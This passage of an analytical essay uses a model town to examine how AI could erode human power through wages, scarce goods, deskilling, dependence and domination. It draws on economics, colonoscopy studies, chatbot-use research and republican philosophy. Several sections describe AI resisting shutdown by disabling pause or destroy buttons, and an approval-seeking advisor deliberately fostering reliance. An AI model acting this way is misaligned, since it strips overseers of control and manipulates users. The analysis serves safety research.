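L is labour, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. An AI that can do any job counts as extra labour, and the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by a factor of 1,000ᶜ. If c = 0.1, the wage halves.

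Better technology can make up for this. If A doubled, the wage would return to its old level. Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years but must eventually run into physical limits. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Better technology doesn't make land more affordable for workers in this model, because a higher A raises rents as much as wages. By the time A has doubled and the wage has recovered, rent is about a thousand times what it was, so a wage that used to rent a thousand square metres now rents about one. However small c is, the wage measured in land falls in proportion to the growth in labour. Barnett gives the example of food, which could become expensive if AIs bid up the price of the land it grows on.

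Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, is less sure that wages would fall. In the simplest models, they fall only if AI is a nearly perfect substitute for workers and output grows more slowly than labour and capital combined, as it does when land is fixed. Trammell thinks fixed resources have only a weak effect at present, because a small share of output pays for natural resources. With c = 0.05 in Barnett's formula, a thousandfold expansion would lower wages by about 29%, not by half. But Trammell also says wages could fall without a shortage of land. If machines become very productive on their own, owners may move capital from the tools people use to production that needs no people.

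A more hopeful result comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, where computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Each worker's wage is eventually limited by the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AI. To see why, imagine that a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces as it did before. The group would earn its old wages there. If those were higher than its new wages, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already arrange production as efficiently as they can. So the new wages must be at least as high as the old ones. (*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds conditions under which AI raises the real wage, even as labour's share of income falls.)

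Restrepo notes that this argument breaks down if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. A town that owned its fields could still withdraw and farm them, but one that rented them might be outbid. Even then, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would rise. People as a whole would be better off if they owned the land, though someone who owned none could lose.

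### When scarce goods become more expensive

The price of land doesn't have to rise just because AI makes other things cheap. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a raw resource that people can either consume or turn into the automated good. The total rent on land is

rent = (β/γ) · (M − qX)

Automation raises the rent on land only if people end up spending less on automated goods. M is the total amount of the raw resource, qX is the amount that goes into automated goods, and β and γ are how strongly people want land and the raw resource. Suppose β = γ, M = 100 and qX = 40, so the rent is 100 − 40 = 60. If automation halves the price of the automated good and people buy the same amount, qX falls to 20 and the rent rises to 80. If they buy three times as much, qX rises to 60 and the rent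 falls to 40.

Computing power doesn't have to stay expensive either. In one of Song's simulations, better technology lets a fixed stock of computers do more and more work, and the rent on them falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, a hard limit on how much the computers can process keeps limiting production, and the rent rises from 446 to 607.

How much of the scarce good each party gets depends on what it owns as well as what it can spend:

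share of land used = (1 − δ) · share of purchasing power + δ · share of land owned

Here δ is β/(β + γ), or a half in the example above. Purchasing power is what a party has left after buying automated goods, not counting income from land. If the town has 1% of the purchasing power and owns no land, it gets 0.5% of the land. If it has the same purchasing power but owns half the land, it gets 25.5%. It could keep its whole half, but it prefers to rent some out. As long as the AI can't seize the land or force the town to sell, ownership guarantees the town an option that it would otherwise have only a chance of winning in a contest.

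Equalising land ownership doesn't always equalise access. In Song's simulation, it halved inequality of access when the people with the most purchasing power also owned the most land. But when people with less purchasing power owned more of the land, the two differences cancelled out and access was already equal, so equalising ownership made it unequal.

### Taking goods out of the contest

Many goods aren't positional. Factories can make more medicine and clothing, and one person's vaccine doesn't make another's less effective. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) argues that Hirsch defines positional goods far too broadly, citing college education as an example. It adds that he never made a convincing case that the scarcity of things like holiday homes in the Hamptons is a problem, since people could learn to live with it.

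*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people have other sources of income, such as investments. That would give the town plenty of cheap goods. But the town could get a plot by the lake only if its income kept up with the AI's spending.

Technology can also increase the supply of scarce goods. A new road eases congestion, and Restrepo expects AI to help expand land and energy supplies. This helps the town only if supply grows quickly compared with the AI's spending. If the AI still spends 990 and the town 10, doubling the plots to twenty raises the number the town can expect from 0.1 to 0.2. The town could expect five again only if there were 500 plots.

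Rules can help more directly. If the region sold votes the way it sells the plots, a town with 1% of the spending would get about 1% of the votes. A one-person, one-vote rule gives each resident an equal vote however much the AI owns. The AI could still spend money to influence how people vote, so campaigns may still depend on who spends more.

The region could also reserve two of the ten plots for residents, which would guarantee the town two plots however much the AI spent. Or it could hand out points that nobody can sell. Song shows that each party then gets a share of the good equal to its share of the points, which is the lakeside formula with points in place of money. If the town and the AI had equal points, each would get five plots, and the AI's wealth would make no difference. But the town couldn't trade its points for something it wanted more than land.

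When money no longer decides who gets a scarce good, some other rule has to, and the AI might have an advantage under that rule too. If the region gave the plots to whoever applied first, the AI could apply in milliseconds, but its speed and wealth wouldn't help it in a draw where each resident got one ticket.

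## Can people have more options than before and be more dependent?

The sociologist Richard Emerson set out a theory of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In this theory, one party, B, depends more on another, A, if B badly wants things that A controls, and less if B can easily get those things elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Emerson defined this power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power without using it.

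On this theory, people can gain options and lose power at the same time. If an AI supplies good things they never had before, they have more to lose by falling out with it. They also have fewer alternatives if they stop maintaining their own ways of getting things.

### A town that loses its skills

Suppose the AI starts helping the town with engineering, teaching and paperwork. The town still decides about its school, stream, market and common, and with the AI's help it can also run a clinic and a bus service. It now controls six yes-or-no matters instead of four, so it can reach 64 outcomes, or 6 bits.

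Over the next twenty years, the town's engineer retires without a successor, and the teachers forget how to plan lessons because the AI plans them. If the AI stopped helping, the town could still hold its market and allow houses on the common, but it couldn't run a school or dam its stream, which would leave it with 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes.

| | With the AI's help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI started helping | – | 16 outcomes (4 bits) |
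| Afterwards, if the old skills lapse | 64 outcomes (6 bits) | 4 outcomes (2 bits) |
| Afterwards, if the town keeps them | 64 outcomes (6 bits) | 16 outcomes (4 bits) |

The town's options increase by 2 bits if we count them while the AI is helping, whether or not the skills lapse. But the town can't make the AI keep helping, so if the skills lapse, its guaranteed options decrease by 2 bits.

The effect of an option penalty also depends on its baseline. If the penalty compares the AI's action with doing nothing for one step, the AI can withdraw its help without penalty, because withdrawing help is doing nothing. If the comparison is with an AI that had never acted, the AI is penalized for withdrawing, since the town would otherwise have had 16 outcomes and now has 4. But the AI can still build up the town's dependence without penalty, because the town has 64 outcomes, more than the original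 16, for as long as the help continues.

### Planning for an AI that stops

Heitzig and Potham accept that their objective needs an addition to discourage dependence, and they sketch two. One makes the AI assume that at every step it might stop working, temporarily or permanently. The other makes it assume that it might become corrupt and start working to minimise human power. Both make the AI take into account what people could do without its help.

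A one-step version shows how much protection this gives. Say the AI stops working with probability q. If the town has become dependent, it has 6 bits when the AI works and 2 when it doesn't. If the AI had left the town alone, the town would have 4 bits either way. The dependent town's average is

6(1 − q) + 2q = 6 − 4q

This is below 4 only if q is more than 50%, so an AI that averaged bits would accept a great deal of dependence.

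Heitzig and Potham's formula is more cautious. It averages 2^(−bits), which is large when people have little power, and the AI tries to keep that average low. The independent town scores 1/16. The dependent town scores

(1 − q)/64 + q/4

which is higher, and so worse, if q is more than 20%. The designer can make the AI more cautious still by raising each term to a higher power. If the terms are squared, the comparison is between 1/256 and (1 − q)/4,096 + q/16, and the AI rejects dependence once q is above 1/17, or about 6%.

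The AI may also have a better choice than leaving the town alone. Perhaps the townspeople could keep their old skills by practising them, but this would take so much time that they would have to give up the bus service. They would then have 5 bits with the AI and 4 without it.

| What the AI averages | Leaves the town alone if q is above | Helps while the town practises if q is above |
|---|---|---|
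| Bits | 50% | 33% |
| 2^(−bits) | 20% | 7.7% |
| The square of 2^(−bits) | 5.9% | 1.2% |

Each column compares one alternative with full dependence. Practice is attractive at much lower values of q because the town gives up only one bit while the AI works.

A well-built AI might honestly estimate its chance of stopping at one in a thousand, and it would then accept dependence under every rule in the table. The designer therefore has to impose a higher figure. Heitzig and Potham suggest a chance per step greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the AI has a 1% chance per step of stopping for good, about half of the discounted future comes after it has stopped. This is well over the 20% limit, so the AI would reject dependence. It would also decline to give a lot of help that people would have welcomed, even though it hardly ever fails.

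An AI that turns hostile could do more harm than one that stops. If helping the town had given the AI control of the electricity, a hostile AI might be able to block everything and leave the town with 0 bits. When the alternative is a town that kept the AI out and still has its 4 bits, the 20% limit drops to 1/21, or just under 5%.

All of this requires the AI's model of the world to include forgetting. If the town can always go back to its old 16 outcomes in the model, dependence appears harmless.

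### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also work out when their AI would let people switch it off. They study a person who has y bits of power while the AI works and x bits while it doesn't. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit, but the AI expects the person to press it with some probability at every step.

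In most cases, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. Destroying the AI deprives the person of its help permanently rather than for a time, as pausing does. The AI also disables the pause button if it expects people to use either button too often, or if y − x is too large, meaning that they rely on it too heavily. For example, with y = 100 and x = 90, the AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step.

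That figure comes from an appendix that weights power by raising the number of bits to a fixed exponent. The paper's main formula instead raises 2 to the number of bits. With that formula's caution settings at 1, a gap of 10 bits would lower the limit to about 1 in 1,000.

The same formula shows what dependence does to the town's control over the AI. Without a pause button, the town has 6 bits. With one, it has 7 bits while the AI is running. During a pause, it has 3 bits if its skills have lapsed and 5 if they haven't. Suppose the AI expects the town to pause it with probability p. For the dependent town, the button is worth having if

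(1 − p)/128 + p/8 < 1/64

which holds only if p is below 1/15. If the town had kept its skills, the limit would be 1/3. A dependent town could therefore lose its pause button for using it a fifth as often.

The hedge against corruption should give the AI a reason to leave the destroy button on, since people facing a hostile AI would need it. But a hostile AI could disable the button unless somebody had already put it out of the AI's reach.

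### Do people really lose their skills?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors in Poland who regularly used such a tool performed when it was off.

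The study looked at colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, 795 before their clinics introduced it and 648 afterwards. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the odds of finding one were 31% lower after AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, especially because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

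A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The mix of patients the doctors examined without AI may also have changed.

A later trial in Norway found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

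| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate, though not a smaller one. The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. All seven had also been gaining experience for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss.

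Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held steady after their clinic adopted AI. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", but three years of practice could have hidden a loss there as well.

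*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. But all these doctors had learned to work without AI, and they still did so at least some of the time. The town's case is worse, because its engineer retired and nobody learned to do her job.

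### What people hand over to a chatbot

Evidence from chatbot conversations covers far more people but shows less about what they could do on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

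They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. A severe risk of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day.

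Sharma and colleagues also rated how much people relied on the AI. At the severe level, people said they couldn't get through the day without it, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. Reliance this severe was rare, though it occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people who lacked or had rejected other support. The more people relied on the AI, the more often the conversation put their beliefs, values or actions at risk.

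In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have come to trust the AI more, or different people may have started rating conversations.

These figures don't measure the kind of dependence the town has. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't test what anyone could do without the AI. They also filtered out purely technical uses at the start, so an engineer who could no longer design a dam without Claude would hardly affect the results. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had a risk rate below 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle.

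### Advice that people stop questioning

Oberman models how reliance could grow even when an AI can only talk. Let ε (epsilon) be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. After each message it becomes

new ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

where η (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. After 100 such messages, ε has risen from 0 to 0.63.

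In Oberman's example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't, and the AI recommends the easy one. The person can always choose either task, so the number of available actions never changes. But the share of the value they can guarantee themselves, 1 − ε, has fallen to 37%.

Oberman then asks when an AI that wants approval would build reliance on purpose. Oberman assumes that people who rely on the AI rate its answers more highly. In the worked example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points now, because it is a little less useful, but raises it by 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. The later gains add up to 0.097 points if 14 rounds remain, which is less than the 0.1 points lost, and to 0.102 if 15 remain, which is more. So the AI doesn't build reliance in sessions of 15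 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. If sessions never ended, it would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person was following 47% of its advice, and give its most helpful answers after that.

Testing the AI before release therefore can't show whether it is safe, because people's reliance on it hasn't started to grow yet. Oberman considers two remedies. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of their guarantee people can lose. Wiping the AI's influence often enough, by keeping sessions short and erasing its memory, removes its incentive to make people rely on it. Neither remedy undoes the effects of advice people have already followed. They also don't restore forgotten skills, which the model leaves out. For example, a driver who stops following spoken directions after a year may still not know the way.

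This proof is about a simplified advisor and isn't evidence that any existing chatbot behaves this way. Its central assumption has some support. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk to their beliefs, values or actions. But they did so less often than average when the conversation showed signs that they had acted against their values, often with regret.

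### Specialisation

The obvious reply is that everyone already depends on others. Hardly anyone in a rich country could grow their own food or set a broken leg, and few would want a life in which they had to. Specialists are better at their jobs because they do little else, so people who rely on them have more options overall. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowering if someone forgets how to navigate by the stars once they have satellite navigation.

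Patients can gain more from AI in colonoscopy than they lose when doctors' skills decline. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Weighing that gain of 14.4 percentage points against the Polish loss of 6, patients do better overall as long as the AI is available for at least 3 examinations in 10. This comparison is rough, because the patients and doctors differed. The experienced doctors in Norway, however, gained nothing from AI, so nothing would have offset any loss of skill.

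Specialisation is usually safe because people can go elsewhere. If one baker closes, another will sell them bread. Suppose the town buys help from three AIs instead of one, and each stops with probability 20%. If they fail independently, all three stop with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, which is low enough for the town to accept dependence even under the most cautious rule that squares the terms. If they are copies of the same model, one fault could stop them all, and the probability of all three stopping could be as high as 20%.

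Ordinary specialists also depend on their customers. A baker who refused to sell bread would soon have no income, so the baker and the town have power over each other. Emerson thought people try to correct unequal dependence, for example by finding other suppliers, wanting the goods less, or joining together so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Joining together works only if the stronger party still needs somebody, so a town that boycotted an AI that didn't need its business would harm only itself.

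### When institutions need people less

Much of ordinary people's influence over governments and companies comes from being needed by them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI could weaken this influence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions can't function without people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and a willing army had reason to pay for schools and extend political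 rights.

Even dictators need people, at least to staff the police. Officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats people too badly risks losing the loyalty of the forces it recruits from among them. If AI systems did the policing, they could carry out orders that human officers would have refused.

Taxes show how people could lose this influence while keeping every option. Suppose the region's government collects 80 a year from its residents and 20 from the AI. If the residents refused to pay, the government would lose 80% of its revenue and would have to listen. Then the AI's profits grow until it pays 920 a year. The residents still pay 80 and can still refuse, but refusing would now cost the government only 8% of its revenue. The residents have the same income, votes and right to protest as before, but the government has much less reason to care how they use them.

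Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Such states can be less responsive to their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is suggestive, but it tests only part of the argument, because every state so far, even an oil-rich one, has needed people to run its ministries and serve in its army.

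The change could happen without anyone choosing it, because each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in command of its defences may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to lobby against rules that would stop them. Critics dispute how far this would go.

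One common proposal is for the state to tax AI companies and share the money among citizens. This could leave people with more to spend than they ever earned. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on their governments for money, rather than the other way around as in the past. If the region paid each resident a generous income out of the AI's 920, the residents could do more than before, but the government could take away most of their options by stopping the payments.

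## Does power that is never used make people less free?

A government funded by taxes on an AI could stop paying its residents, but it might never do so. If the money arrives every month for fifty years and people spend it as they please, it is hard to say what they have lost. Philosophers disagree about whether such people are less free. This matters for option penalties because an AI could also gain the ability to override people and never use it.

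### Why a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the view that unused power makes people less free. He argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make, even if it never does.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes the model from ancient Rome, where a slave lived under a *dominus*, or master. A kind master might let a slave do as they liked all day, but the slave still needed the master's permission. A modern example is an employer who could fire workers for what they say about politics. The workers all speak at election time because the employer lets them, but they still depend on the employer's will.

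Interference covers more than force. It includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it and credibly threatening to do any of these. An AI that could mislead the town about what a dam would cost has the power to interfere, even if it can't physically affect the dam.

Power is "arbitrary" here if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects, whether or not the holder uses it capriciously. In later work, Pettit calls such power "uncontrolled". In an example from *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend keeps the promise, they restrict the drinker's choice without dominating the drinker, because the drinker set the terms. But if the friend holds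 on to the key whatever the drinker says, they dominate the drinker, even if they act out of concern for the drinker's health.

Pettit uses the same idea to explain how people can live under laws and still be free. A state doesn't dominate its citizens if they control it together, by voting and by challenging its decisions in the courts, the media or the streets. These challenges have to be effective, though nobody has to win every time. If the state builds a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think it was bad luck rather than officials' ill will.

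Pettit doesn't ask for complete protection either. He is most concerned with security in basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

### A friendly superintelligence

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to an AI far more intelligent than people that cares about their interests. The argument has four steps:

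1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have that power, and could outwit any attempt to limit it.
3. Friendliness would affect only what the AI wanted to do, and would leave its power as it was.
4. People would therefore do as they liked only for as long as the AI let them, so they would not be free.

An AI that interferes only for people's own good still makes them less free, as a benevolent dictator does. Sparrow is more sympathetic to an AI that asks people what they want and does it, but people must also be able to stop a power whose reasons don't convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI, which is why they worry so much about making it friendly.

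A harder case is an AI that is guaranteed never to want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but answers that people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow questions whether a machine with such constraints would still be an agent, and doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. The constraints would also be dangerous if the AI's fixed idea of people's interests differed from their own.

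It therefore matters a great deal whether an AI cannot want to interfere or just never will. According to Simpson, Pettit once drew a similar distinction for people, allowing that an internal check can remove domination if it disables someone the way a phobia does. A decision to behave well isn't enough, because the person could reverse it. So if the AI has a veto over the town's affairs, the town would need to know whether training has made the AI unable to use it or merely unwilling, and fifty years without a veto would be consistent with either.

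Sparrow expects people in such a world to behave like pets, working to please the AI in case it turns against them and finding it harder to make their own plans. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) finds that algorithms already in use for digital advertising and social media threaten the same kind of freedom.

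*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why the usual republican remedy for domination by an institution, which is to narrow its mandate or replace its officials, might fail. A central bank can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. But if the domination comes from the gap in capability itself, redesigning the institution won't remove it. A legal right to overrule the AI would protect the town only if the town could overrule it in practice.

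### The right kind of master

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument, if it works, also gives people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could override anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well as to a friendly superintelligence.

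The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine that can't form certain desires is an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and believers don't usually think God is less of an agent for being unable to have immoral desires.

Luck doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but replies that perhaps people shouldn't want to be completely free. Luck imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates people.

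Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children because removing it entirely would deprive children of care and intimacy, which matter more. Luck suggests that people should likewise want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something can still interfere when interfering is right.

The alien example shows that freedom from domination can be worth giving up for something else. It is less useful as a guide to living with a real AI, because it assumes that the AI interferes for the right reasons, which is what people would most need to check. The comparison with parents is also limited, because courts can restrain parents and children grow up, while a superintelligence might answer to nobody and stay in charge permanently. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the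 right kind of agent.

### Unused power as a risk

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older idea that people are free to do whatever others don't prevent them from doing. They think this idea can explain what is wrong with living under a master, because power can reduce freedom in two ways before anyone uses it.

Power that is never used can make people less free by closing off combinations of choices. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures freedom by counting sets of options that a person can exercise together, at the same time or one after another. Suppose the AI would end the town's market, by cutting off its electricity, if the town dammed its stream. The town can still have the dam or the market, but not both. It loses the 4 of its 16 combinations that include both, leaving 12, even if it never thinks of building a dam and the AI never cuts anything off. A list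 of single choices wouldn't show this loss, because each choice is still available.

The other way unused power can make people less free is by making interference more likely. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference would be if they tried to act. If the town has learned not to propose anything the AI dislikes, the AI may never have used its veto and still be certain to block a dam if the town proposed one.

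Heitzig and Potham's measure, which also accounts for probability, roughly indicates how large the loss is. Suppose the AI can veto any change the town tries to make, and the exponent is 2 as before.

| Chance of a veto if the town tries to change something | Town's power |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 bits |
| 1% | 3.97 bits |
| 10% | 3.72 bits |
| 50% | 2.25 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

Carter and Kramer's view implies that the town in the second row has lost very little freedom, while Pettit's implies that the AI dominates the town in every row, including the first.

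Republicans object that a slave with a reliably kind master would then count as almost free. Carter and Shnayderman report the usual answer that such a case is highly unrealistic, because masters' moods change and less accommodating people may take their place. If a master really were that reliable, the slave would have no cause for constant fear, so there would be no reason to call the slave unfree.

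That answer is convincing for human masters, but an AI might make the unrealistic case real. If its developers could show that the chance of a veto was one in a million and would stay there, Carter and Kramer would have to call the town practically as free as before. Sparrow would still call it unfree. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether the two accounts of freedom reach similar verdicts because they describe the same thing or because they describe two things that usually occur together. With a very powerful and very reliable AI, those two things would not occur together.

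Nobody can yet give the town such a guarantee, and in practice the two sides would often recommend the same precautions. Kramer's advice for making oppression less likely is to stop people from accumulating oppressive powers.

### Could any crowd dominate anyone?

If unused power is enough for domination, it may be impossible for anyone to be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but none could alone. All three are kind. He does what he wants only because they let him, so by Pettit's reasoning they dominate him. The same reasoning may apply to everyone, since we all live among people who could overpower us by joining forces.

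Simpson adds the case of a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well. His neighbours might once have attacked him for this, but all of them have come to reject caste. Only their own convictions now stop them from attacking him, and on Pettit's account that is not enough to make him free.

Pettit could answer that only a single person or an organised body can dominate, but then it is unclear how citizens can control the state. No citizen can stop a government alone, so Pettit has to say that many people together have a power that none of them has individually. Simpson argues that if they can use this power against a government, they can also use it against any one of themselves. Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection, as does Dowding in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*.

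Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group isn't able to do something merely because it would succeed if its members acted together. The members must also know that they share the wish to act, and have a plan that is obvious to all of them. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours would overpower her if they attacked together. Even if two of them secretly want to, neither knows that the other does, and asking would be risky. As things stand, they can't attack her together, so they don't dominate her.

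Suppose a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early 20th century. If all the white customers know that the others would back anyone who ordered that person to leave, they already have the power, as a group, to force the person out. They dominate the Black customer even if nobody gives the order.

Pettit makes a similar point about citizens, who have ready-made ways of acting together to check a government, such as elections and court cases, but none for persecuting a particular person. The rules of the road likewise let drivers avoid collisions together but give them no way to attack cyclists together. Kolodny argues that the people could simply stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state doesn't give them a plan for stopping those checks.

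This reply answers the claim that every crowd dominates everyone, but it makes Lovett and Pettit's account rely on probability for groups that are close to being able to act, much as Carter and Kramer's does. Lovett and Pettit concede that a slave may have good reason to fear three masters who could easily reach an agreement. They say the slave would be afraid because the masters will probably gain the power to interfere, not because they already have it.

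The objection doesn't help much against Sparrow, because a single AI with a veto doesn't need anyone to join it. The reply may also be weaker for groups of AIs than for groups of people. The jogger is safe because her neighbours don't know what the others are thinking and would take a risk by asking one another to join in. A thousand copies of one model, each running a small service in the region, might be able to predict one another's choices and settle on the same plan without asking.

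But Pettit's defence puts a condition on Sparrow's conclusion. Pettit holds that an agent dominates people only if it can interfere with them now and knows that it can. An agent that might gain this ability later is a danger, and how seriously to take it depends on how probable that is. If the AI grows from 16 outcomes to 65,536 without gaining any means of interfering in the town's affairs, it doesn't dominate the town, even if it is clever enough to acquire a veto next year. Sparrow's argument therefore holds only for a superintelligence that already has the means to override people. One that is intelligent enough to acquire those means but doesn't yet have them would threaten people's freedom without having taken it away.

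### What an option measure would have to count

The two accounts give different verdicts on the town, and neither always matches the number of outcomes the town can guarantee itself.

| The town's situation | Pettit | Carter and Kramer | Outcomes guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI grows but can't interfere in the town | As free as before | As free as before | 16 |
| The AI can veto any change but would almost never do so | Dominated | Hardly less free | 1 |
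| The AI can veto any change and would veto the dam | Dominated | Less free | 1 |
| A court under the citizens' control would forbid the dam | Not dominated | Less free | 8 |

If Carter and Kramer are right, a careful enough option measure can capture all the harm that unused power does to freedom. It has to count combinations of choices and predict how the AI would respond to actions the town has never tried. Heitzig and Potham's measure could do both if it had a good enough model of the AI and its list of goals included the combinations. An option penalty based on that measure would then count the AI's threat to the market as soon as the AI was disposed to carry it out.

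If Pettit is right, even an accurate prediction of the AI's behaviour is not enough to measure people's freedom. The measure has to include what the AI is able to do, as a count of guaranteed options does. Otherwise, it will leave out a veto that the AI is certain never to use.

On Kolodny's own theory, as Pettit describes it, people can object to being another person's inferior, which depends on more than what the powerful person is able or likely to do. A powerful person can prevent that inferiority by refusing to use or welcome the power. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has power over her under the law and custom of the time. By Kolodny's standard, she would not be his inferior if he were entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretted having the power. Kolodny also holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior in this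 sense, so the town could not complain of being the AI's inferior, though it might have a complaint against the people who control the AI.

Even a count of guaranteed options doesn't quite measure domination as Pettit understands it. In the last row of the table, the court halves the number of outcomes the town can guarantee, just as an AI with a veto over the dam alone would. Pettit would object only to the AI, because the citizens control the court. To match Pettit's account, the measure would have to record who can overrule each party that can veto the town's choices.

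## If people gain in absolute terms, does a smaller share of power matter?

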